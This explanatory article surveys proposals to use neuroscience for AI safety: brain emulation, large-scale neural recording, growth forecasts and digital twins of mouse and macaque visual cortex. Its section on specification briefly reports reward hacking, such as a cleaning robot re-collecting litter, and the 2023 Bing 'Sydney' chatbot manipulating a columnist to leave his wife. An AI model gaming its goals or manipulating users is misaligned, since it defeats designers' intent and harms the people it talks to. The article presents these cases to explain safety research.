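# Neural recording, brain mapping and brain models as routes to AI safety

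## The idea of using neuroscience for AI safety

AI safety research tries to make artificial intelligence helpful to people and keep it from doing harm. Some neuroscientists, AI researchers and funders think studying brains could help. They propose recording the activity of neurons, mapping the connections between them and building computer models of both. They hope the results will show how to make AI systems behave reliably. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (November 2024), is the fullest survey of these proposals.

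Neurons are cells that carry electrical signals. A neuron sums the input from other neurons, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels down a long fibre to the cell's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, where it triggers the release of chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and animals learn largely because experience changes those strengths.

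An artificial neural network is a much simplified software analogue of a biological one. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). To set the weights, a training program runs an example through the network, computes a loss L (a measure of how wrong the answer was) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After very many such steps the network can do its task, although nobody has written down how it does it.

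### The argument

Mineault and colleagues start from the premise that humans are the only known agents capable of general intelligence. Whether that is still true depends on how one defines general intelligence, but the argument would also work with the weaker premise that people have far longer experience with humans than with any other general intelligence.

The second premise is that humans often behave in ways one would want from an AI system. They cope with conditions very different from any they have met before, explore the world with some care, work out from context what a speaker means, and cooperate. The roadmap concedes that people also wage war and make biased judgments, so it proposes copying only selected traits.

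According to this argument, these traits depend on how the brain is built and how it learns. Evolution has shaped the brain so that it constrains behaviour and allows people to learn from a society and take part in it. Mineault and colleagues write that the human capacity for cooperation comes "in part" from neural architecture. Courts, reputations and the roughly equal strength of individuals also restrain people, and an AI system with a brain-like design would not automatically face any of these constraints.

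Studying brains may therefore show engineers how to build the same constraints into machines. This is quite uncertain, because someone can know that a trait has a biological cause without knowing what that cause is or whether it would work in software.

Ideas from neuroscience have shaped AI before. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) traces convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, to the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who described feature detectors that repeat across the visual cortex. It also notes that fewer ideas have moved from neuroscience to AI in recent years, as developers turned to larger computers and more data. Convolutional networks made AI more capable, but not necessarily safer. For safety, Mineault and colleagues cite only smaller cases, such as brain-inspired defences against manipulated images and methods for inspecting networks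 that borrow from neuroscience. They prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability.

Other versions of the argument focus on other traits. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who co-wrote the roadmap, suggests in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that the instincts of social species, which humans have used to domesticate animals, could inspire work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) starts from the observation that in animals a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Much of the wider field, called NeuroAI, has other aims. A second, later paper with the main title *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. It concentrates on physical skill,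 brittle learning and the heavy use of energy and data, only some of which bears on safety.

### Three safety problems and three levels of description

Mineault and colleagues group the problems that brain research might fix under robustness, specification and assurance, a scheme they borrow from the AI company DeepMind. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set it out in the first post of the company's AI safety blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories.

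Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a standard image-recognition network that confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after a change to the image that a person cannot see. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Robustness also covers out-of-distribution inputs, which differ markedly from anything in the training data, such as a child running into the road in a snowstorm while the traffic light is broken.

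Specification means getting a system to pursue the goal its designers intended, which may differ from the one they wrote down. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of litter it picks up could tip out the bin and pick up the same litter again. *Safe Machine Learning*, a page from the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls this kind of behaviour reward hacking and links to a list of more than 40 examples of systems that exploited a badly specified goal. Language models can also behave in ways their designers didn't intend. In February 2023, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney, declared its love to a newspaper columnist and tried to convince him to leave his wife. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, uses that case to introduce AI safety to its readers.

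Assurance means being able to check what a system is doing, before and during its use. Suppose a network for reading chest scans has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of the disease. It would score very well on that hospital's scans, and only inspecting what its units respond to, or testing it on scans from other hospitals, would expose the fault.

The scheme leaves out some of the dangers that Mineault and colleagues list, including races between companies and the deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and a better model of the brain would not remove either of these.

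The roadmap also classifies ways of describing brains, using three levels from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr distinguished these levels for any system that processes information, such as a cash register. The computational level covers the problem the machine solves, which is adding prices. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it follows to add them, for instance using decimal digits with carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, which are cogs in an old till and transistors in a new one. For a brain, the three levels would cover the goals its learning serves, how its visual system represents an image, and which neurons and synapses produce that representation.

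Choosing a level means betting on which details of the brain matter. A simulation at the implementation level is probably many years off and would use computing power very inefficiently. A more abstract model would need less computing power but might omit the details that make brains robust, and nobody can yet say with confidence which details those are. Mineault and colleagues conclude that no single level is likely to suffice and recommend work on all of them. That is sensible given the uncertainty, but it also shows that the field is still far from having a definite target.

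### From brain emulation to the 2024 roadmap

The oldest of the proposals, whole brain emulation, initially had no connection to AI safety. It involves scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on the subject in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote up the results in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They distinguished emulation, which reproduces a system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, from simulation, which mimics its outward results. Their reasons for studying emulation were scientific, economic, philosophical and personal (back-up copies of oneself). They discussed artificial intelligence mainly as a technology that might overtake emulation or speed it up.

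Sandberg and Bostrom also held that one could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, given a list of its parts and the rules by which they change state. The selective copying that the 2024 roadmap favours requires more understanding, because an engineer has to know what produces cooperation and what produces aggression to keep the first and leave out the second.

Bostrom argued in 2014 that whole brain emulation would be a safer route to general AI than the alternatives, and by 2023 shortening forecasts for AI had given the idea some urgency. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that shares human values because it derives from human brains. According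 to the report, the strategy depends on three conditions: human-level AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and doing so does not create other risks or ethical problems. Participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received small prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

The institute held another workshop in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024, with more than sixty participants and a wider subject. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, sorted the ideas into four pathways:

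- hi-fi emulation, which would build a digital human brain from biological detail
- lo-fi emulation, which makes do with partial data, animal models and machine learning
- brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer and might help people use AI and keep it aligned
- prosocial approaches, which try to give AI systems particular human traits and values.

Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli, Joanne Peng and Andrew Payne all attended, and were among the fifteen people who wrote the roadmap that appeared that November. Several of the fifteen work for organisations that fund or develop neurotechnology, so they have a professional interest in the research they recommend. Mineault and colleagues cite a workshop where participants judged emulation to be potentially the most impactful neuroscience route to AI safety, but also the least feasible. They write that this led some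 researchers to look for more tractable alternatives.

Even *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper that favours more brain-like AI, calls the roadmap's methods, such as digital twins of whole animals and the use of large amounts of brain data to adjust AI systems, theoretically compelling but rather ambitious for current neuroscience and machine learning. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay, was written by someone who took up emulation mainly out of concern about advanced AI and spent a year on a 175-page report about it. The speed of AI development has since made the writer less certain that emulation would help with that concern, and the essay now puts more weight on emulation's value for science.

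### The eight proposals

Mineault and colleagues list eight proposals, many of which had appeared only in white papers, blog posts and short presentations. Their shorter summary lists seven, leaving out the evolutionary curriculum. The table below uses their classification. Proposals marked "all three" aim to simulate a human mind together with the properties that matter for safety, and so would bear on robustness, specification and assurance.

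| Proposal | What researchers would do | Level of description | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train models to predict how sensory neurons respond, find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Algorithmic | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Learn a model of brain activity and behaviour from recordings and run it in a virtual body | Algorithmic and implementation | All three |
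| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from maps of their wiring and measurements of their activity | Implementation | All three |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up models that treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities | Computational | All three, with assurance named separately |
| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Adjust AI systems so that they represent the world more as human brains do | Algorithmic | Specification and robustness |
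| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI systems through stages that imitate natural evolution | Computational | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from behaviour and neural data what brains learn to optimise | Computational | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study artificial networks with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains | None assigned | Assurance |

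Both proposals that address only specification are at the computational level, as one would expect, since specification and the computational level both concern a system's goals. Interpretability has no level of its own, presumably because its tools can be used at any level.

### Four kinds of brain model

Several of the proposals use models of the brain. Researchers sometimes use the terms "digital twin", "whole-brain simulation" and "foundation model" interchangeably. Mineault and colleagues distinguish four kinds of model, but acknowledge that the boundaries between them are blurry.

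A sensory digital twin is an artificial neural network that learns to predict how neurons respond to a stimulus. It learns a function f(i(t)) → s(t), where i(t) is the input at time t, such as a frame of film, and s(t) is the list of responses of the recorded neurons. It usually learns from single-neuron recordings, and it may also use other information, such as the animal's eye position. Researchers judge it by how well it predicts the neurons' responses.

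An embodied digital twin has to model a whole animal, so it must reproduce the loop in which brain activity produces movement, movement changes the surroundings, and the surroundings supply the next input. Mineault and colleagues take their criterion for success from a footnote in the 2008 report. Given the state x(T₀) of brain and body at one moment, the model should predict the state x(t) at every later time to within an error ε. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in the same footnote that chaotic systems cannot meet this kind of criterion, because small initial differences grow until the prediction no longer matches reality, and that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic. They suggested a softer standard, under which the model's error need only stay below the brain's own noise.

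A biophysically detailed model is built from the bottom up. Its builders start with the connectome, which is the map of neurons and the synapses between them, and the electrical properties of the cells. The model's activity emerges from these components. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, can be modelled this way from its complete wiring diagram. Modellers can also build an embodied twin of the worm without using the wiring, by training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the worm's next activity and behaviour from what it has just done.

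A foundation model of neural data is a large AI model that learns general patterns from many recordings, usually without labels. The recordings may come from single neurons, electrodes on the scalp, or fMRI, a scan that tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The term describes a way of building models, and any of the other three kinds could contain a foundation model.

These categories overlap in practice. Meta's TRIBE v2, described in IBM's *The brain in the machine*, learns from brain recordings of people watching films, listening to speech and reading text, and it predicts brain responses to material it has never encountered. Meta calls it a foundation model, but it performs the task that the roadmap assigns to a sensory digital twin.

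A model may also predict brain responses accurately without explaining them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help the field understand how brains work. This matters for AI safety because engineers can't tell what to copy from a model that is as opaque as the brain it imitates. Mineault and colleagues expect to overcome this problem by examining how the models work internally. A digital twin is an artificial network, so researchers can study it with the methods they already use on AI systems and run experiments that would be impossible in a living animal.

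## Recording the activity of many neurons at once

Most of the brain models described above learn from recordings, so the quality of the recordings limits how good the models can be. An ideal method would detect every spike of every neuron in a brain throughout the animal's life. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a brain as fully recorded if a method captures more than 90% of its neurons at once and resolves every spike. They found no species in which anyone had done this. Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, who wrote the report with three others, also worked on the 2024 roadmap.

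Scalp electrodes and fMRI can monitor a human brain without surgery, but each measurement blends the activity of thousands or even millions of neurons. To follow single neurons in a mammal, researchers have to open the skull, and they usually then use either electrodes or microscopes.

### Electrodes

When a neuron fires, ions flow across its membrane and briefly change the voltage in the fluid outside. A metal contact within about a tenth of a millimetre can pick up this change, called a spike. A Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon needle with 960 contacts along its shank, which is 10 mm long in the version surgeons have used in patients. The experimenter can read 384 of the contacts at once, each about 30,000 times a second. One spike usually appears on several neighbouring contacts, in a pattern that depends on the cell's shape and position. Spike-sorting software groups similar patterns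 and attributes each group to one neuron. It can make mistakes when two cells produce similar patterns or when the brain moves relative to the probe.

Electrodes can time a spike to within a millisecond, and they reach deep structures because the probe passes through the tissue above. Their main weakness is that a probe detects only the cells beside its shank, so even an experiment with several probes records between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons. Adding many more probes would injure the brain.

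Laboratories get around this partly by pooling data from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium, inserted Neuropixels probes 547 times in 115 mice and recorded from 267 brain areas while the animals performed the same decision task. The Allen Institute for Brain Science recorded over 200,000 units (groups of spikes that probably come from one neuron each) from 81 mice. Pooled data can show what neurons in many areas do during a task, but not how all those neurons interact, because each animal supplied only a small part of the data.

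Surgeons have used the probes in people during brain operations. One study of eight patients isolated 596 neurons, up to about 100 at a time, in recordings of 10 to 20 minutes. The brain shifts with every heartbeat and breath, which reduces the number of neurons researchers can isolate.

### Calcium imaging

Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers genetically engineer neurons to make a protein, usually a version of GCaMP, that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. They either inject a virus that carries the gene or create a line of animals that inherit it. They then film the cells through a microscope. In mammals, they do this through a window in the skull. The film shows where each neuron is, and researchers can restrict the protein to the types of cell they want to study.

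The glow lasts much longer than the spike that caused it. One common version, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and about 150 to lose half of it. The newer jGCaMP8f takes about 2 to 7 milliseconds for the same rise and about 40 for the same fall. Several spikes in quick succession often merge into a single rise in brightness, so calcium imaging shows roughly how active a neuron is. It also misses individual spikes in many types of neuron.

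Depth is a second limit, because brain tissue scatters light and a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. An ordinary fluorescence microscope, which excites each protein molecule with a single photon, works down to about 0.2 or 0.3 mm. A two-photon microscope uses infrared light, which scatters less, and the protein glows only if two photons reach it at almost the same time. That rarely happens outside the focus of the beam, so nearly all the glow comes from one point. Two-photon microscopes reach 0.6 to 0.8 mm into the cortex. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 mm, but they are slower and heat the tissue more.

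Two-photon microscopes also trade speed against coverage. They scan one point at a time, typically completing 30 images a second for a single plane and 1 to 5 for a stack of planes. Covering more neurons at the same speed leaves the beam less time on each one, so the microscope collects fewer photons and the signal is noisier. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of public datasets in which noise rose steadily as the number of neurons grew from hundreds to thousands, unless the experimenters slowed the imaging.

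Light beads microscopy eases this constraint. It splits each laser pulse into about 30 copies, each focused at a different depth. The copies arrive a few nanoseconds apart, so the timing of each flash of fluorescence shows which depth it came from. A single sweep across the surface therefore samples all the depths. Researchers have used this method to record up to one million neurons across the upper surface of a mouse's cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues give the speed as 2 images a second in their main account of the mouse, but elsewhere in their report they give about 1, or 6 to 10, for recordings of this size. The method does not remove the limit on depth, and even a million neurons are only about 1.4% of the mouse brain.

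Other microscopes trade speed against coverage differently. A light-field microscope captures a whole volume in one exposure, and software then reconstructs the depths. *Simultaneous whole-animal 3D-imaging of neuronal activity using light field microscopy* (2014) describes a recording of a larval zebrafish at 20 frames a second. The software picked out 5,379 signals, most of them from individual neurons. A year earlier, another group used light-sheet microscopy, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, to record about 80,000 zebrafish neurons once a second. Multiplying neurons by frames per second gives about 108,000 measurements a second for the first recording and 80,000 for the second. The two methods gathered data at similar rates, although the light-field recording covered far fewer neurons and sampled them more often.

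### Imaging voltage directly

Some researchers replace the calcium sensor with a protein that responds to the voltage across the membrane. In principle this combines the precise timing of electrodes with the wide view of a microscope. But the signal is much weaker. The protein's brightness changes by 2% to 50% for a change of 100 millivolts, whereas calcium sensors can brighten by more than 1,000%. The voltage sensor also has to sit in the membrane, a small part of the cell, and the outlines of neighbouring neurons overlap in the image. Experimenters compensate by using more light, but the damage it causes usually limits a session to minutes.

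In mice, voltage imaging has followed just over 300 neurons at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes. In a single larval zebrafish, it has followed about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 frames a second. This is probably the closest anyone has come to recording a large part of a vertebrate brain spike by spike.

### The largest recordings by species

The table below gives the widest recordings at single-neuron resolution that Zanichelli and colleagues list, as of September 2025.

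| Species | Neurons in total | Neurons recorded at once | Speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (roundworm) | 300 | About 150 | 1.7 images a second | Moving freely, 16 minutes per worm |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80,000 | 1 image a second | Head held still |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands, in the upper third of the brain | 8 to 12 images a second | Head held still |
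| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to 1 million | About 2 images a second | Head held still, cortex only |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 on one probe | Spikes timed to the millisecond | During brain surgery |

Whole-brain recording is less advanced in fruit flies than in zebrafish, although their brains are similar in size. Air-filled breathing tubes run through the fly's brain and distort the light, and its neurons are unusually small. One group surgically removed the tubes and imaged the entire brain 28 times a second. However, the imaged points were 10 micrometres apart along the depth axis, and most central neurons in a fly are 2 to 6 micrometres wide.

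Holding the head still also restricts what the animal can do, so the largest recordings cover only a narrow range of behaviour. A mouse can carry a two-photon microscope that weighs under 3 grams, but it records only about 1,000 neurons at once, a thousandth of the most recorded in a mouse whose head is held still. Zebrafish larvae swim in bursts of up to 10 cm a second, so keeping one under the microscope requires moving either the stage or a set of mirrors to follow it. Moving the stage changes how far and how often the fish swims.

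Even a perfect recording of spikes would miss the hundreds of kinds of signalling molecule that neurons also release, which act more slowly or over longer distances. Sensors exist for only a few of them. A recording also shows which neurons are active together, but not which of them drives the others. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by using light to activate neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. One team did this in *C. elegans* while imaging the rest of the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the worm's wiring diagram did not predict.

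### How fast the numbers are growing

Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record simultaneously has doubled every 5.2 years for electrophysiology and every 1.6 years for imaging. Estimates of this kind start from a list of published experiments, with the year and the number of neurons for each. If the numbers grow exponentially, their logarithms plotted against the year fall along a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time T:

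N(t) = N₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/T)

N₀ is the number of neurons recorded in the starting year t₀. If the trends continue to 2035, electrodes would record about 10,000 neurons at once and imaging about 10 million. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate a long-run doubling time of roughly five years, with a sharp acceleration once optical methods spread. They cite the roadmap among their sources, so their estimate is only partly independent support.

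Calculating back from the 2035 forecasts puts the 2025 trend lines at about 2,600 neurons for electrodes and about 130,000 for imaging. The imaging figure is far below the existing record of one million, presumably because the line reflects typical recordings as well as the largest ones. The imaging forecast is also less certain than the electrode forecast because it extends a much faster trend with a shorter history.

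A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, 7,000 times as many as electrodes are forecast to record at once in 2035. Closing that gap would take about 12.8 doublings at 5.2 years each, or about 66 years, so electrodes would reach the whole mouse brain around 2101. That is very slow compared with the pace of AI. Imaging, which is forecast to reach 10 million neurons, would then need only 2.8 more doublings, or about four and a half years.

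The imaging calculation shouldn't be taken as a prediction, because researchers increased the count largely by imaging more of the brain's surface, which is limited. Light scattering confines single-cell imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 mm of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no current or easily foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed. They allow one exception, neural dust, which they call speculative. It consists of implants 50 to 100 micrometres across that draw power from ultrasound and send readings back in its echoes. So far researchers have tested larger versions in the nerves and muscles of rodents. Nobody has worked out how to deliver vast numbers of the implants into a brain or tell their signals apart.

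The number of neurons recorded also doesn't show how often a method measures each one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by the sampling rate, which they cap at 200 measurements a second so that sampling far faster than neurons fire does not inflate the totals for electrodes. On this measure, the million-neuron mouse recording yields about 2 million measurements a second. A complete recording of the mouse brain would yield 14 billion, so the million-neuron recording covers 1.4% of the neurons but captures only about 0.014% of the information. The zebrafish voltage recording yields more than the mouse recording, at least 5 million measurements a second, from at most 33,000 neurons.

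The growth rate on this measure depends on the period. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same report, gives a roughly fivefold increase per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years. The full report gives about a hundredfold increase since 2008, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

### How much data is open to everyone

Training a large model on brain activity requires data from many laboratories. Mineault and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of neural recordings are freely available. For recordings of single neurons, they also estimate a total of 3.3 million neuron-hours (the number of neurons multiplied by the length of the recording). That total is small enough that a single recording can equal about 4% of it. ZAPBench, a public dataset from one larval zebrafish, covers over 70,000 neurons for about two hours, or about 140,000 neuron-hours.

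Ten datasets account for over 94% of the neuron-hours, and all the others together supply fewer than 200,000. A model trained on everything available would mostly learn from the animals, brain areas and tasks that a few projects chose. An hour of a neuron's slow calcium signal also counts the same as an hour of its precisely timed spikes. Whether the existing data is enough depends on how quickly a model improves with more of it, which researchers have studied most closely in the visual cortex.

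### How many neurons a model needs

Recording every neuron may not be necessary, because neurons do not act independently. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, one number can describe both. The dimensionality of a population is the number of independent patterns needed to describe its activity.

Researchers often estimate the number of dimensions in a population's activity with principal component analysis. They treat the activity of N neurons at one moment as a point in a space with N axes. They find the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If 30 directions capture nearly all of the variation that isn't noise, the activity has about 30 dimensions, and a recording of somewhat more than 30 well-chosen neurons could in principle track the state of the whole population.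 This works only if the patterns are widely shared, because a pattern confined to one small, unrecorded region will not show up in neurons elsewhere.

Mineault and colleagues give about 30 dimensions for *C. elegans*, hundreds for the zebrafish and between 10,000 and 1 million for the mouse. Recordings of the worm and the fish already include many more neurons than there are dimensions. The mouse range is an extrapolation, since nobody has recorded a whole mouse brain.

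One is that the measured dimensionality depends on how many neurons the experimenters record. The group that recorded up to a million mouse neurons found that the number of reliable dimensions kept rising as they included more cells, with no sign of levelling off. If dimensionality D grows as a power of the number of neurons, D = c · N^α, the forecast depends heavily on the exponent α. Extending a measurement from 10,000 neurons to 70 million multiplies D by about 84 if α is 0.5, and by 7,000 if α is 1. These results differ by a factor of about 84, which would almost account for the hundredfold range.

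The length of the recording also limits the estimate, because a recording cannot reveal more dimensions than it has frames, however many neurons it covers. An hour at 2 frames a second has 7,200 frames, fewer than even the lowest estimate for the mouse, so short recordings can't determine how many dimensions there are. The estimate also depends on what the animal is doing. A mouse that stands on a treadmill and watches a screen probably uses fewer patterns of activity than one that is foraging or fighting. Finally, researchers have to decide how weak a pattern can be before they dismiss it as noise, and a stricter threshold gives a lower estimate.

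The number of dimensions affects which recording method is worth pursuing. If the mouse brain has about 10,000, the electrode recordings forecast for 2035 would be just about sufficient, provided the probes were spread across the whole brain. If it has a million, electrode recordings would need more than six further doublings, which would take about 35 years. Imaging could record enough neurons in that case, but it could not reach most of the brain.

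## A predictive model of the visual cortex

Most sensory digital twins model the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes signals from the eyes. The signals first reach an area called V1, where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. They then pass to areas such as V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to more complex shapes and whole objects. V1 is one of the best-studied areas of the brain, but the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that researchers did not know what 85% of it was doing. Mineault and colleagues think digital twins can now predict most of what single neurons in these areas do. They hope engineers can use the twins to make AI vision harder to fool.

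### Training a twin

An animal looks at thousands of images, or at films, while experimenters record its neurons with electrodes or calcium imaging. This produces a list of pairs, each made up of an image and the response of every recorded neuron to it. The experimenters set some pairs aside for testing, and a training program works through the rest:

1. The program feeds an image into the core, an artificial network that all the neurons share. The core turns the image into a list of features φ₁, φ₂, …, such as an edge at a certain angle in a certain place.
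2. Each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights that combines the features into a predicted response. For neuron n the prediction is r̂ₙ = g(wₙ₁φ₁ + wₙ₂φ₂ + … + bₙ), where g is a function that keeps the result positive.
3. The program compares the prediction with the recorded response rₙ. A common measure of the error is the Poisson loss, r̂ₙ − rₙ · log r̂ₙ. It is smallest when the two are equal, and it allows for the fact that strong responses vary more than weak ones.
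4. The program adds up the errors of all the neurons, adjusts the weights of the core and the readouts to reduce the total, and moves on to the next images.

The core learns what the neurons have in common, and each readout learns how one neuron differs from the others. Researchers can therefore keep a trained core and fit only new readouts when they record from other neurons.

A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. To allow for this, experimenters show some test images several times and measure how much the responses vary between repeats. They then remove this noise from the score:

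FEVE = 1 − (E − σ²) / (V − σ²)

FEVE stands for the fraction of explainable variance explained, or explained variance for short. V is the total variance of the neuron's responses, σ² is the part that comes from noise, and E is the model's mean squared error. If V is 10, σ² is 4 and E is 5.5, the model explains 1 − 1.5/6, or 75%, of the explainable variance. Some studies instead report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The square of a noise-corrected correlation is approximately the explained variance.

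### One core for many mice

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin of the mouse visual cortex that is now a starting point for much of this research. Mice with their heads held still watched natural videos on a screen and could run on a treadmill while a two-photon microscope recorded neurons in several visual areas. Besides the core and the readouts, the model has one module that uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position, and another that accounts for running speed and pupil size. Removing either module lowered accuracy by only 2% to 3%. The model was 25% to 46% more accurate than the best earlier model of this type when both were trained on the same data.

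A recording session lasts about an hour, which limits what a model can learn from one mouse. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They froze this core and fitted the other modules to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video from each. For comparison, they trained complete models, including the core, on each new mouse alone.

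Mineault and colleagues summarise the result as 16 minutes of data doing as well as 76. The published paper gives the 16-minute figure only for predicting responses to drifting striped patches, where models without the shared core needed more than an hour of data to do as well. For natural videos, the shared core reduced the data needed from over 60 minutes to under 30. The target in that comparison was a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65, which corresponds to an explained variance of about 42%. A model that reaches this target is useful, but it still misses more than half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's response.

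The striped patches also tested generalisation, because the training videos contained no artificial patterns. The model predicted responses to flashing dots, moving dots and noise patterns as well. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for a particular angle, its estimate of that angle typically differed from the measured one by only 4 degrees. Although the team had trained the model without anatomical information, a simple classifier could use a neuron's readout weights alone to tell which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

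Other researchers now run experiments on such models. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used Wang and colleagues' twin to study which parts of an image can change without altering a neuron's response. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a twin of the nerve endings that carry signals from the eye to a structure below the cortex.

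*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, covering more than 2.3 million neurons. The model can predict a neuron's activity from the video, from earlier activity, from the activity of other neurons, or from a combination of these. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.29 for the winner of the main track of Sensorium 2023, a public competition for models of mouse visual cortex. These correlations are for single trials and aren't corrected for noise, so they can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' figures.

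Developers have made much of their progress in language models by building larger networks. Willeke and colleagues tested networks with between 1 million and 300 million parameters, and found that predictions of neural activity improved little beyond 80 million. More recordings continued to help, but slowly. When the team increased the number of sessions from 8 to 323, a 5-million-parameter model's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on a task that combined video with earlier neural activity. The team concludes that data is now the bottleneck, and suggests that richer recordings might bring sudden gains like those seen in language models, though so far this suggestion rests only on analogy.

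Accurate prediction also doesn't prove that a twin works in the same way as the brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the internal processing of Wang and colleagues' model and concluded that it processes stimuli differently from the mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) calls the general problem underdetermination, meaning that models with different internal computations can fit the same responses. An engineer who copied such a model might therefore copy the wrong computation.

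### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and plotted explained variance against recording time for three visual areas. In each area, the points roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = sigmoid(a · log t + c), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The recording time is t, the slope a determines how quickly accuracy rises, and c shifts the curve left or right. The team extrapolated the curves to estimate how much recording time would bring the average explained variance to 80%. The estimates were about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4.

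All but one of the studies behind these projections used still natural images, so the curves may not apply to other stimuli. The studies used different images and processed their data differently, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. They also tested their models on images similar to those in the training data. Mineault and colleagues therefore describe the projections as a best case.

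Typical electrode sessions last at most 3 to 4 hours. Macaque V1 would fit into one session, but V4 would require implanted electrodes or a method that can follow the same neurons over several days. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also suggests that V4 is harder to model. It kept only neurons whose predicted and average recorded responses had a correlation above 0.4, and 84% of neurons passed in V1, compared with 52% in V4.

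The S-shape is easy to explain if the core is already correct and the program only has to learn a readout. Suppose the readout has M weights, the experimenters have collected N responses, and the noise has variance σ² on a scale where the signal's variance is 1. More responses pin the weights down more precisely, and the share of the signal that remains unexplained is approximately Mσ² / (N + Mσ²). The explained variance is the rest:

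FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mσ²) = sigmoid(ln N − ln M − ln σ²)

This is the same curve with a slope of 1. A readout with more weights, or a noisier recording, moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. A faulty core does more damage because it can limit the score however long the recording lasts. For example, some V1 neurons keep responding to an edge when it moves slightly. No weighted sum of pixel brightnesses can reproduce that, so a core that only passed on the pixels would limit the score in this way. Mineault and colleagues found in simulations that a worse core both lowers this limit and slows the learning of the readout.

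The roadmap then uses data from a 2021 study of mouse V1 to estimate separate slopes for readouts (1.13) and cores (0.15). It does not give the base of its logarithm, but the derivation above works only with natural logarithms. The readout slope also supports this, since it is close to the theoretical value of 1 for natural logarithms. With base 10, the theoretical value would be about 2.3.

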